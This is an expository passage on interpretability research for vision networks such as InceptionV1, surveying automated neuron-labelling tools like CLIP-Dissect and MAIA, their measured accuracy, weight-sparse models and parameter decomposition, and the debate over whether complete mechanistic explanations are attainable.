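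Suppose the original network is right 70 per cent of the time. If accuracy falls to 60 per cent when researchers delete the curve detectors but only to 68 per cent when they replace them, the explanation recovers 0.8 of the accuracy the curve detectors contributed. Researchers must not train the substitute, because training could restore the accuracy without anyone understanding how.

Small errors would compound across the network. InceptionV1 has twelve main layers, counting each block as one. If replacing a layer kept 95 per cent of the correct answers, and the losses were independent, replacing all twelve would keep 54 per cent. Researchers would also have to check each class separately, since overall accuracy can stay high even when accuracy on a few classes falls sharply.

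Nobody can run this test on all of InceptionV1 yet, because there is no complete explanation to substitute for the network. For the ten curve detectors, the handwritten version could be the substitute.

### Labels from a fixed list

Programs can label neurons much faster than people can. An early one, Network Dissection, relies on images that people have marked. The InceptionV1 researchers disagreed with many of its labels for the layer mixed3b. Neurons that seemed to detect curves, boundaries or eyes were weakly matched to whole objects, which a layer so early in the network is unlikely to detect. The program matched neuron 372 most closely with cats, but the neuron appears to detect whiskers that point left.

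The cat label is understandable, because cats have whiskers and a program limited to a list will pick the closest entry. But the label leaves out the direction of the whiskers, which someone would need to know to understand the neuron's weights to a head detector.

*CLIP-Dissect* (Oikarinen and Weng, 2022) removed the need for marked images by using CLIP, a model that measures how well a picture matches a piece of text. It labels all the neurons in five layers of a ResNet-50 in four minutes. It still chooses labels from a list, but anyone can add words to the list without marking any pixels. At this speed, labelling every neuron in InceptionV1 no longer takes much labour, so the main question is whether the labels are right.

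### An agent that runs experiments

A label that comes only from photographs may name something that merely occurs alongside what the neuron detects. Rott Shaham, Schwettmann and colleagues (2024), in *A Multimodal Automated Interpretability Agent*, therefore built MAIA, an agent that tests its guesses. MAIA uses GPT-4V, a language model that can also process images, to write short programs that run experiments on a neuron. It can:

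- find the 15 photographs in a collection that most excite the neuron
- generate new pictures from a written description
- edit a picture, for example by adding antelope horns to a horse
- ask a fresh copy of GPT-4V, which doesn't know the current guess, to describe the regions that excite the neuron

The last tool serves the same purpose as Cammarata's labelling of photographs without seeing their activations.

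Nobody knows the correct label for a real neuron, so Rott Shaham and colleagues also built 85 artificial ones whose correct labels they knew. Some responded to one thing, others to either of two unrelated things, and others to one thing only when another was present, such as a dog with a leash. Judges who knew the correct label preferred MAIA's description to that of MILAN, an earlier program that only describes photographs, in 73 per cent of comparisons, and to a human expert's in 53 per cent.

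This result is encouraging, but the artificial neurons respond only to things that an object detector can reliably find, so they are probably easier to describe than many neurons in mixed3b. New pictures based on MAIA's descriptions often excited real neurons in three networks about as much as pictures based on experts' descriptions. Rott Shaham and colleagues found that people still had to supervise MAIA, because it sometimes favoured its first guess or drew conclusions from too few images.

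### How much the labels predict

Oikarinen, Yan and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Crowd-Sourced Evaluation of Neuron Explanations*, tested labels against a neuron's whole range of activations. They asked people to mark which images contained the thing a label named, and computed the correlation between these marks and the neuron's activations. They compared five labelling methods on 100 random neurons from each of two networks, a ResNet-50 and a vision transformer:

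| Method | Average correlation |
|---|---|
| Linear Explanations, limited to one concept | 0.19 |
| CLIP-Dissect | 0.16 |
| MAIA | 0.12 |
| INVERT | 0.12 |
| Describe-and-Dissect | 0.12 |

A correlation of 0.19 means the label accounts for less than 4 per cent of the variation in a neuron's activation. MAIA, which runs experiments, did no better than much simpler programs. Oikarinen and colleagues suggest that MAIA's labels are too specific because it concentrates on the strongest activations. If a neuron responds to most dogs but most strongly to wet spaniels, the label "wet spaniel" fits the photographs that activate it most but excludes nearly all the other dogs it responds to.

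The labels may be more useful than these low scores suggest. The people marking the images made mistakes about 13 per cent of the time, which lowers the correlation, especially for rare things. A yes-or-no label also can't predict how strongly a neuron responds. But many neurons respond to several things, and one label can't cover them all. In an automated version of the test, one variant of Linear Explanations scored 0.18 on the ResNet-50 with a single concept and 0.29 when it could combine several (4.4 on average).

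Oikarinen and colleagues paid about $65 to label 100 neurons in the ResNet-50 with MAIA, and $116 for 100 in the transformer. At those prices, labeling 10,000 neurons would cost between $6,500 and $11,600. That is far less than centuries of research would cost, but the labels don't provide the same level of understanding.

### Testing labels with generated pictures

Two methods from 2026 use generated pictures to check labels, much as the earlier researchers used drawn curves. *LINE* (Zaigrajew, Piechota and colleagues, 2026) uses a language model to suggest a label, then generates five pictures of it and measures how strongly they excite the neuron. The language model receives the scores and suggests another label, and this usually repeats for ten rounds. For one neuron, the search started with labels such as "pool table" and "dumbbell" and ended with "weightlifting". About a quarter of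 the final labels weren't on the starting list.

Zaigrajew and colleagues measured a label's accuracy by the probability that a picture of the labelled thing excites the neuron more than a control picture does. LINE averaged 0.95 and CLIP-Dissect 0.84, where guessing would give 0.5. On the same neurons, however, activations correlated only very weakly with an automatic estimate of how well each image matches the label. The correlation averaged about 0.05 for LINE and 0.02 for CLIP-Dissect.

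A label can score well on the first measure while leaving out most of what the neuron responds to. Suppose a neuron fires equally strongly on 1,000 of 10,000 images, including all 100 images of dogs. The probability that it responds more strongly to a random dog image than to a random image without a dog is 0.95, counting ties as half. But "dog" covers only a tenth of the images that excite the neuron, and the correlation is only 0.30. Zaigrajew and colleagues acknowledge that their search may follow just one of the things a polysemantic neuron responds to.

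Ji, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Select, Hypothesize and Verify*, try to avoid this by grouping the image patches that most excite a neuron and labelling each group. They then generate pictures for each label and count how many excite the neuron more than 99 per cent of ordinary images do. One neuron passed this threshold on 98 per cent of the pictures of a curly, dense coat but only 26 per cent of those of small round beards, so the first label is much more credible.

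On a ResNet-50, the average rate was 86 per cent, against 58 per cent for CLIP-Dissect. But this is partly because Ji and colleagues' method discards any label that scores below the initial average and then recomputes the average. If four labels score 90, 80, 40 and 30 per cent, the average is 60, and discarding the last two raises it to 85 without improving any label. Without this step, the method's average was 73 per cent. The method also skips neurons that have no clear preference.

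Discarding bad labels is sensible for someone who wants a few reliable ones, but it leaves some neurons unlabeled in an account of the whole network. Ji and colleagues also studied only the layer just before the class scores, where neurons are more likely to match everyday words than in a layer like mixed3b. All these methods describe what excites a neuron, so researchers still have to read the weights to find out how the network uses the neuron's output.

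### Later work on weights

More recent attempts to read algorithms from weights mostly use language models. Gao and colleagues compared their sparse models, in which most weights are zero, with ordinary models that predicted text about equally well. For simple tasks, the circuits in the sparse models were about 16 times smaller on average. Deleting just the circuit for a task from the full model severely damaged performance on that task, so the circuits were necessary as well as sufficient. This is stronger evidence than the researchers had for the dog-head circuit.

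*Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) reports that a substantial fraction of the non-zero weights in weight-sparse transformers can be understood one at a time, unlike those in ordinary models. Building an interpretable network is therefore easier than interpreting an existing one. Gao and colleagues tried to connect the two kinds of model by training a sparse model together with simple conversions between its activations and those of an ordinary model.

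Parameter decomposition works on existing networks. Instead of asking what each weight does, researchers split all the weights into components that add up to the original network and hope that each component performs one recognisable step. *Interpretability in Parameter Space* (2025) describes a version that works as follows:

1. Write the network's parameters as a sum of components.
2. For each input, use gradients to estimate how much each component affects the output.
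3. Keep only the most important components, and train them to reproduce the original output on their own.
4. Penalise components that are more complicated than necessary or spread over too many layers.

The third step is necessary because the same weights can be split in many ways. Take a layer that copies two inputs to two outputs. Its weights can be written as either of these sums:

$$\begin{pmatrix}1&0\\0&1\end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix}1&0\\0&0\end{pmatrix}+\begin{pmatrix}0&0\\0&1\end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix}\tfrac12&\tfrac12\\[2pt]\tfrac12&\tfrac12\end{pmatrix}+\begin{pmatrix}\tfrac12&-\tfrac12\\[2pt]-\tfrac12&\tfrac12\end{pmatrix}$$

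When only one input is active at a time, the first split needs only one component at a time, while the second always needs both. The first split therefore scores better under the method, and it is also easier to understand because each of its components copies one input.

Cao, Pruinelli and Thai (2026), in *Weights Read and Write Features*, narrow the choice further by tying each component to the features it takes from the activations or adds to them. They applied this method to Qwen-3-8B, a language model with over a thousand times as many parameters as InceptionV1. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (2026) uses a related method to study how a language model closes brackets and chooses between words such as "his" and "her". It also reports an experiment in which the model's parameters were edited by hand, similar to the weight-editing test that Olah and colleagues proposed in 2020.

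### Whether to aim for a complete account

Some critics think the whole aim is mistaken. Dan Hendrycks and Laura Hiscott titled their 2025 commentary "The misguided quest for mechanistic AI interpretability". *Sparse Weight Decomposition for Efficient Circuit Extraction* (2026) cites it alongside work that continues this research.

The record on InceptionV1 gives critics a good case. Over several years, a skilled team roughly labelled a tenth of a small network and thoroughly tested a few families of neurons. Larger networks have far more parts, and nobody has shown that one can be described briefly enough for people to understand. A nearly complete account may not be much safer to rely on than a partial one, because a dangerous behaviour could depend on the unexplained parts.

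Researchers can also fix some problems without a complete account of how a network works. Rott Shaham and colleagues used MAIA on a network that had learned to recognise four dog breeds partly by their backgrounds. When they changed which backgrounds went with which breeds, the network classified 73.1 per cent of images correctly. MAIA examined 50 neurons and chose 22 that seemed to respond to the dogs themselves, without anyone having to explain how the network computed them. A new classifier using only these neurons reached 83.7 per cent. A purely statistical method did slightly better, at 86.5 per cent, but it needed training images in which the backgrounds were already balanced.

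However, Rott Shaham and colleagues already knew that the backgrounds were the problem, because the dataset's designers had created it. Olah studied weights because nobody can test every input, so testing is least reliable for faults that nobody has thought to look for. Partly repairing a known fault doesn't answer this objection, and Rott Shaham and colleagues themselves warn that MAIA may miss faults.

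Those who continue can also reply that the amount of work isn't fixed. Rotated copies reduced the work on the curve circuit by a factor of about 50, programs can now suggest labels in minutes, and sparse training makes circuits smaller. But the evidence for these reductions is uneven. The labels predict only a small part of what neurons do, and the 16-fold reduction in circuit size applies to simple tasks in models that Gao and colleagues trained to be readable.

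A partial explanation of a network can also be useful. With the replacement test, researchers could measure how much of the network's accuracy an explanation preserves, then decide whether explaining more is worth the effort. An explanation that recovers 80 per cent of the accuracy might be enough for a dog breed classifier. Average accuracy would be the wrong measure for a system that could do serious harm in rare situations, because an explanation could recover almost all of that accuracy and still leave out the dangerous cases.
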